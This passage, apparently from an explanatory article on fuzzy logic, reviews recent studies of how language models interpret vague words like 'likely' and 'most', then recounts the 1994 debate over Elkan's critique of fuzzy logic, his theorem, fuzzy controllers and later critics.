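Banerjee and Pal also treat "This book is an absolute cracker" as a Z-number, ⟨excellent, definitely⟩. They saw two main obstacles, which were representing word meanings in a form a machine can use and getting a machine to arrive at its own degree of certainty. Their extension, the Z*-number, adds the context, the time and the speaker's feelings, so a translator has even more to supply. Recent work in this area includes *An Efficient Computational Framework for Discrete Fuzzy Numbers Based on Total Orders* (2025), which deals with fuzzy numbers over a finite scale.

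### Vague words in language models

Researchers have begun to measure what language models do with words such as "most" and "likely". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a probability from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. Their probabilities were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and somewhat higher for most of the others.

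The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50, so a single curve drawn around the human average would describe neither group.

Petridis and colleagues also tested something close to the first and last steps of Zadeh's method. They gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, was off by 27.7 points, more than the 25 it would have been off by if it had answered 50 every time. Fifteen of the 19 models had an average error below 25 points.

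Giving a sensible number for a word is different from using the word sensibly. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer questions and express their confidence in words. They then fitted a value to each expression, so that the values predicted as well as possible whether the answers were right. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions, beside the values that people give:

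| Expression | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The exact figures deserve some caution, because "confident", "positive" and "sure" all came out at 0.839, and a value of zero for "likely" probably reflects a small number of answers. Still, the mismatch is large. On a set of school mathematics problems, the human values predicted GPT-4o's mistakes worse than a coin toss would have. Yet GPT-4o did fairly well in the test by Petridis and colleagues, with an average error of 7 points. It can estimate roughly what people mean by these words, but its own use of them is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) starts instead from a model's measured confidence and uses a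 table of human averages to convert it into a suitable phrase.

A third kind of test requires the model to act on a vague word. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, using one of ten words such as "slightly", "substantially" or "drastically" to say how much more, and had it set the percentage. The ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" each had a median of 50%, and "moderately" had a median of 45%.

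When Tabach also gave the current percentage, it affected the model's answer far more than the word did. From a starting point of 75%, the model's median answer was 80% for all ten words. Some of this is reasonable, because there is less room for a drastic increase at 75% than at 5%. Tabach didn't test how people would respond, but the result shows that a fixed curve for "drastically" would not describe the model's behaviour.

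Combining vague words, as in the Swedes problem, seems to be harder. In *FRoG* (2024), Li, Sun and Liu rewrote mathematical word problems with quantifiers such as "most" and found that larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones, though those models are now well out of date. In *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026), Zhang and Alanwar reported that language models typically interpret "most of most students passed" as "most", when the answer should be closer to "some".

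Whether that is a mistake depends on what "most" means. Zadeh's rule for such chains is to multiply the two quantifiers. With the curve used above, "most" times "most" rises from degree 0 at 25% to degree 1 at about 56%. Both 60% and 80% of students are therefore fully possible, and "most" is an acceptable answer. Zhang and Alanwar get "some" because they represent each quantifier by a single typical value.

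Their remedy is close to what Zadeh wanted. They added a layer to a language model, and this layer estimates a proportion from the text, multiplies it by the typical value of the next quantifier, and picks the nearest of eight words, from "none" to "all". It learns its membership functions in training, so nobody has to draw them. On 900 combinations it had not seen, a small model with this layer was right only 31% of the time, judged by its own typical values. The same model scored 25% with fixed values and 16% with ordinary training alone.

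*Fuzzy Reasoning Chain (FRC)* (2025) relies on the language model itself for the meanings of words, which it combines with degrees of membership. People would then not have to supply the meanings, as they did in Zadeh's method. However, the meanings include the model's biases, and current models still have trouble following the whole procedure accurately.

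## What did critics of fuzzy logic object, and how did he and others reply?

Zadeh's method depends on degrees of membership throughout, and critics had been attacking those since the 1970s. Many of their arguments appeared in a dispute with Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego. Elkan (1993) argued in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* that fuzzy logic worked well in practice although its foundations were unsound. The next year, the magazine *IEEE Expert* printed a revised version with fifteen replies, including one by Zadeh, and Elkan's answer to them. Elkan, Berenji and colleagues (1994) disagreed about nearly everything, including whether there was a paradox.

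### Is probability enough?

The statistician Dennis Lindley argued in 1987 that probability is the only sensible way to describe uncertainty, and that it can do anything its rivals can do, but better. Peter Cheeseman, an AI researcher, had defended a similar view in 1985. In the 1994 debate, Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel supported it with a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox showed that if numbers from 0 to 1 measure how plausible statements are, and meet a few modest requirements of consistency, they have to follow the rules of probability.

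Zadeh replied, as he usually did, that degrees of membership do not measure chance. The fuzzy researchers Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets made the same point against Elkan with the example of a man who is 1.75 m tall. His height is known, but he is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. They added that Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of modern probability theory, had separated degrees of truth from degrees of uncertainty in the 1930s. Cox's theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it applies to statements that are either true or false.

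Elkan had a good answer to this. The degree to which a man of a given height is tall might just be the probability that people would call him tall if they knew only his height. That fits the practice of taking membership degrees from a poll, but it doesn't fit the min rule. As with the tall, blond Swedes, the share of people who call a man both tall and heavy depends on how much the group who call him tall overlaps with the group who call him heavy. The min rule gives the true share only when that overlap is as large as possible.

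Zadeh wanted fuzzy logic to complement probability theory, not replace it. He called a 1995 paper "Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic Are Complementary Rather Than Competitive", and he still held that view in "Is There a Need for Fuzzy Logic?" (2008). In 1994 he set his critics this problem: if X is small, Z is very likely to be large, and if X is large, Z is not likely to be large. What is the probability that Z is large if X is medium?

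Zadeh thought conventional expert systems, programs that apply an expert's knowledge to tasks such as diagnosis, could not answer the question. A statistician could interpolate linearly between the two cases. If "very likely" means 90% and "not likely" means 20%, the answer is about 55%. As in Robert's case, assuming a straight line adds information that wasn't given, but a fuzzy system would also have to interpolate. Zadeh admitted that the fuzzy answer might be too vague to be informative and could take a lot of computation.

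Zadeh was right that vagueness and chance are different, and Lindley's claim about uncertainty doesn't apply to the example of the man who is 1.75 m tall. It is less clear whether vagueness needs its own rules of calculation, since that depends on how well the rules work.

### Tall and not tall

Under the min rule, a man who is tall to degree 0.5 is also "tall and not tall" to degree 0.5. Many critics saw this as a plain mistake, since a contradiction ought to be completely false.

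DeSilva and Attikiouzel gave a starker example of the mistake. Suppose John Doe was on a plane that crashed, and nobody knows whether he survived. If "John Doe is alive" gets a truth value of 0.5, so do "John Doe is dead" and "John Doe is both dead and alive".

This example fails for the reason Dubois, Prade and Smets gave. John Doe is either alive or dead, and the 0.5 measures our ignorance. Fuzzy theorists represent ignorance with degrees of possibility. It is fully possible that he is alive and fully possible that he is dead, but the possibility that he is both is 0. The possibility of two things together can't exceed the smaller of their separate possibilities, but it can be lower. Fuzzy theorists therefore agreed with Elkan that, for uncertainty, the degree of "A and B" can't be calculated from the degrees of A and B alone.

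The case of the 1.75 m man is harder, because there the 0.5 really is a degree of truth. One option is to change the rule so that "A and B" has the degree max(0, a + b − 1). "Tall and not tall" then has degree 0, as the critics wanted, but so does "tall and tall", so repeating a half-true statement makes it false. George Klir and Bo Yuan, who were defending fuzzy logic, acknowledged that systems which restore the classical laws about contradictions lose other familiar laws, including the law that "A and A" is equivalent to "A".

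The other option is to accept that a contradiction can be partly true. People do say of a borderline case that "he is and he isn't". In an experiment published in 2011, Sam Alxatib and Jeff Pelletier showed people a line-up of men of different heights, and many agreed that a man of middling height was both tall and not tall. This partly supports the idea. But some people who accepted the combination had rejected "tall" and "not tall" separately, and under the min rule a combination can never be truer than either of its parts.

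The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith had found a similar problem with concepts in 1981. An apple with stripes is a poor example of an apple but an excellent example of a striped apple. If membership measures how good an example something is, min gives the wrong answer. A defender can reply that membership measures something else, and that the striped apple, though odd, is completely an apple and so has degree 1. This reply works for apples, but it gives up the idea that one number can stand for both membership and typicality, which is often what makes graded membership seem natural.

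In Elkan's own example, the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5 and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. Taking the minimum makes it a watermelon to degree 0.5. Elkan thought the answer should be higher because the two pieces of evidence reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets objected that probability would not give a higher answer either, since "red inside and green outside" can't be more probable than "red inside".

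Ronald Yager, another fuzzy researcher, accepted the challenge instead. He proposed a family of rules with a neutral value. Two degrees above it push each other up, two below it push each other down, and the neutral value itself changes nothing. If the neutral value is 0.5, the melon scores 0.8. One rule of this kind is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)),

which turns 0.6 and 0.8 into about 0.86. This is also the formula that probability theory gives for two independent pieces of evidence when the odds were even to begin with.

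Yager's reply shows that fuzzy logic is flexible enough to get the right answer, but someone has to know that answer already to choose the rule. B. Chandrasekaran, who had built systems for medical diagnosis, reported that doctors combined evidence differently from one disease to another. He doubted that any general calculus, fuzzy or otherwise, lay behind what they did. If he was right, a person has to supply the rules of combination for each subject as well as the membership curves.

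### Elkan's theorem

Elkan's best-known objection was mathematical. He took Zadeh's three rules for "not", "and" and "or" and added a fourth, that logically equivalent statements have the same degree of truth. Then he compared two ways of saying "if A, then B":

- not (A and not B)
- B or (not A and not B)

The statements "not (A and not B)" and "B or (not A and not B)" always agree in bivalent logic but can differ in fuzzy logic. Suppose A is true to degree 0.2 and B to degree 0.3. "A and not B" has degree min(0.2, 0.7) = 0.2, so the first statement has degree 0.8. "Not A and not B" has degree min(0.8, 0.7) = 0.7, so the second has degree max(0.3, 0.7) = 0.7.

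Elkan proved that if the two forms must agree for all statements, then any two statements have either the same degree or degrees that add up to 1. So if any statement is completely false, every other statement must be completely true or completely false, and fuzzy logic would reduce to bivalent logic.

Oscar Garcia described the proof as a picture. A square has the degree of A along one side and the degree of B along the adjacent side, and its diagonals divide it into four triangles. The two forms disagree everywhere inside one triangle. Replacing A with "not A", B with "not B", or both, rules out the other three. This leaves only the diagonals, where the two degrees are equal or add up to 1.

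Nearly all the defenders gave the same reply: fuzzy logic does not accept the fourth rule if "equivalent" means equivalent in bivalent logic. Zadeh showed where the difference comes from. The second form can be rewritten as

(B or not A) and (B or not B).

In the example, the first bracket has degree 0.8 and the second 0.7. Bivalent logic would give the second bracket degree 1, by the law of the excluded middle. Elkan had tacitly assumed a law that fuzzy logic openly rejects. As Enrique Ruspini put it, Elkan had found that fuzzy logic and classical logic are "different logical systems".

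That refutes the claim that fuzzy logic collapses. Trillas and Alsina (2001) showed in *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* that fuzzy logic can keep Elkan's equivalence and still have degrees of truth, but only by giving up De Morgan's laws, such as the one that equates "neither A nor B" with "not A and not B". A review of that paper called Elkan's result an "almost obvious fact" and his paper infamous among fuzzy researchers, partly because it had won a prize. Researchers were still answering Elkan's paper when Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) offered simpler proofs in *On Elkan's theorems* to clarify what it meant.

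Elkan fell back on a more practical objection, that people who write rules for a large system would use such equivalences without noticing. Engineers do simplify rules. Hamid Berenji, a fuzzy researcher at NASA, mentioned replacing "if A, then if B, then C" with "if A and B, then C" to save time. If "if A, then B" is read as "not A or B", that replacement is safe under Zadeh's rules, because both sides have the degree max(1 − a, 1 − b, c). Elkan's equivalence is not safe under those rules. A careful programmer can learn which replacements are safe, so the problem is a nuisance and a source of errors, but it doesn't make fuzzy logic inconsistent.

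Long chains of reasoning can also work in some cases. Dubois, Prade and Smets cited a 1972 result by R. C. T. Lee on resolution, a standard method of automated proof. Lee showed that if all the premises of a resolution step are more than half true, the conclusion is at least as true as the least true of them.

Pelletier, a philosopher and computer scientist who took part in the 1994 debate, had a more serious logical objection. He admitted that philosophical logicians had "pretty much sneered at fuzzy logic". His complaint was that a set of statements in fuzzy logic can be contradictory without any proof being able to show it. One example is the set "the degree of p is not 0", "the degree of p is not 0.5" and so on, with one statement for every possible degree. The statements can't all be true, but any finite number of them can be, and a proof uses only finitely many premises. Pelletier also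 cited a 1962 theorem by Bruno Scarpellini, from which he concluded that no computer procedure could list all the valid statements of full fuzzy logic, the kind with "all" and "some", although such a procedure exists for classical logic.

The Czech logician Petr Hájek later answered part of this criticism. By 1998 he had given fuzzy logic proper systems of axioms, but those that handle "all" and "some" are complete only if degrees of truth may come from other structures besides the numbers from 0 to 1. Pelletier suggested using a few truth values and dividing them when necessary. For example, a teacher could grade an essay good, so-so or bad, and then ask whether a so-so essay is a good, middling or bad example of its kind. This approach would probably work for most of Zadeh's examples.

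### Why did the controllers work?

Defenders of fuzzy logic could point to machines that used it. In the mid-1970s, Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian used it in London to run a small steam engine. Their rules adjusted the heat and throttle according to the steam pressure and engine speed, much as a human operator might describe the job. Fuzzy control later appeared in consumer products. A Matsushita camcorder used it to steady the picture, and the 1994 Honda Accord used it in the automatic transmission, although Honda's brochures called it "grade logic".

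A simple controller for a heater might have two rules: if the room is cool, run the heater at 80%, and if it is warm, run it at 20%. Suppose the room is now cool to degree 0.25 and warm to degree 0.75. The controller weights each rule by how well it fits and takes the average:

(0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20) / (0.25 + 0.75) = 35.

It runs the heater at 35%. As the room warms up, the setting falls smoothly instead of jumping from 80% to 20%.

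Elkan agreed that fuzzy controllers worked but disputed that fuzzy logic was the reason. Typical controllers had fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20, and no rule used another rule's conclusion. Engineers or learning programs tuned the numbers until the machine behaved well. He thought other methods with numerical rules would have done as well, given the same tuning. He also searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers and found no report of an expert system in real use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty.

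Zadeh was surprised and named three examples: Cadiag-2, a system for medical diagnosis, FRIL, and a Japanese securities fund. When Elkan looked them up, he found that Cadiag-2 was still in clinical trials, FRIL was a programming language, and a paper on the fund's trading system reported only that it had been tested. At least as of 1994, Elkan had the stronger case.

The defenders had a stronger case about the small number of rules. Berenji and Yager said that fuzzy sets let controllers work with few rules, because each rule covers a whole region and the controller blends neighbouring rules. Elkan agreed that blending was an advantage but thought it was limited. If every input has five labels, from "very low" to "very high", covering every combination takes 25 rules for two inputs and nearly ten million for ten. Some newer controllers avoided this by working in layers, and Berenji mentioned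 ones for a helicopter and a mobile robot.

Elkan's argument depended on a sharp distinction between controllers and expert systems, which Serchuk later rejected in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*. But he thought that rejecting Elkan's paradox did not by itself justify fuzzy logic, whose supporters still had to explain why it was a good model of vagueness.

Two of the replies conceded more than Elkan had asked for. Zadeh wrote that fuzzy logic in the narrow sense, as a system of reasoning, plays "a very minor role in fuzzy control", just as classical logic does in ordinary control engineering. Mamdani, who had built the steam engine controller, said that a successful application never proves the theory behind it. The widespread use of logic circuits doesn't show that George Boole, whose algebra they use, was right about the laws of thought. Mamdani meant this as a defence,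 because it makes the paradox disappear. But his argument also implies that fuzzy-controlled camcorders and transmissions are very little evidence for what Zadeh said in 2008 about reasoning and conversation.

### "Scientific permissiveness"

Some critics objected to fuzzy logic as a whole. In 1972 Rudolf Kalman, whose filter is used to track aircraft and spacecraft, responded to a talk by Zadeh by calling fuzzification "a kind of scientific permissiveness". William Kahan, a Berkeley colleague later famous for his work on computer arithmetic, called fuzzy theory "wrong, wrong, and pernicious" in 1975. He feared it would encourage sloppy thinking, and he could think of no problem that ordinary logic wouldn't solve better.

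The charge of sloppiness is unfair to the mathematics of fuzzy logic, which is as exact as any other. Kahan's second point is stronger, because a fuzzy controller is an ordinary function from numbers to numbers, and a programmer could write the same function without mentioning fuzzy sets. Fuzzy logic offers an easy way to find such a function from what an operator can put into words, and that may be reason enough for an engineer with a deadline to use it.

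The philosopher Susan Haack argued in 1979 that we do not need fuzzy logic. She denied that truth comes in degrees and thought the theory introduced more complications than it removed. For example, it replaces a vague word with very precise numbers, including an exact height at which a man becomes tall to degree 1. Even Christian Freksa, who defended Zadeh in the 1994 debate, thought numerical degrees "hardly justified" for human concepts and suggested ranking things instead where possible. That would meet Haack's complaint about precision, but a machine could not calculate how much heat to add from the minimum, maximum or average of ranks, as it can with numerical degrees.

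Diamant (2016), in *Computational Intelligence*, criticized computing with words itself, arguing that Zadeh had confused data with information. In a digital image, the data are pixels, which form clusters because of their physical properties. Diamant calls a description of these clusters physical information. A human observer groups the clusters into meaningful things such as faces, and a description of those is semantic information, which exists only in natural language. Diamant held that computers process only data, that semantic information can't be learned from data, and that somebody must give it to the machine. On this view, turning "young" into a fuzzy set discards the meaning the word was supposed to contribute.

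Diamant was right that the meanings in Zadeh's examples came from outside, since Zadeh supplied them. The rest of his argument follows mostly from how he defines information. His claim that contemporary computers were not suited to processing text for its meaning now looks wrong, because language models have since learned to summarise and translate from text alone. He could answer that the meaning still came from outside, in text that people wrote, but that would concede that a computer can process semantic information once it has enough text.
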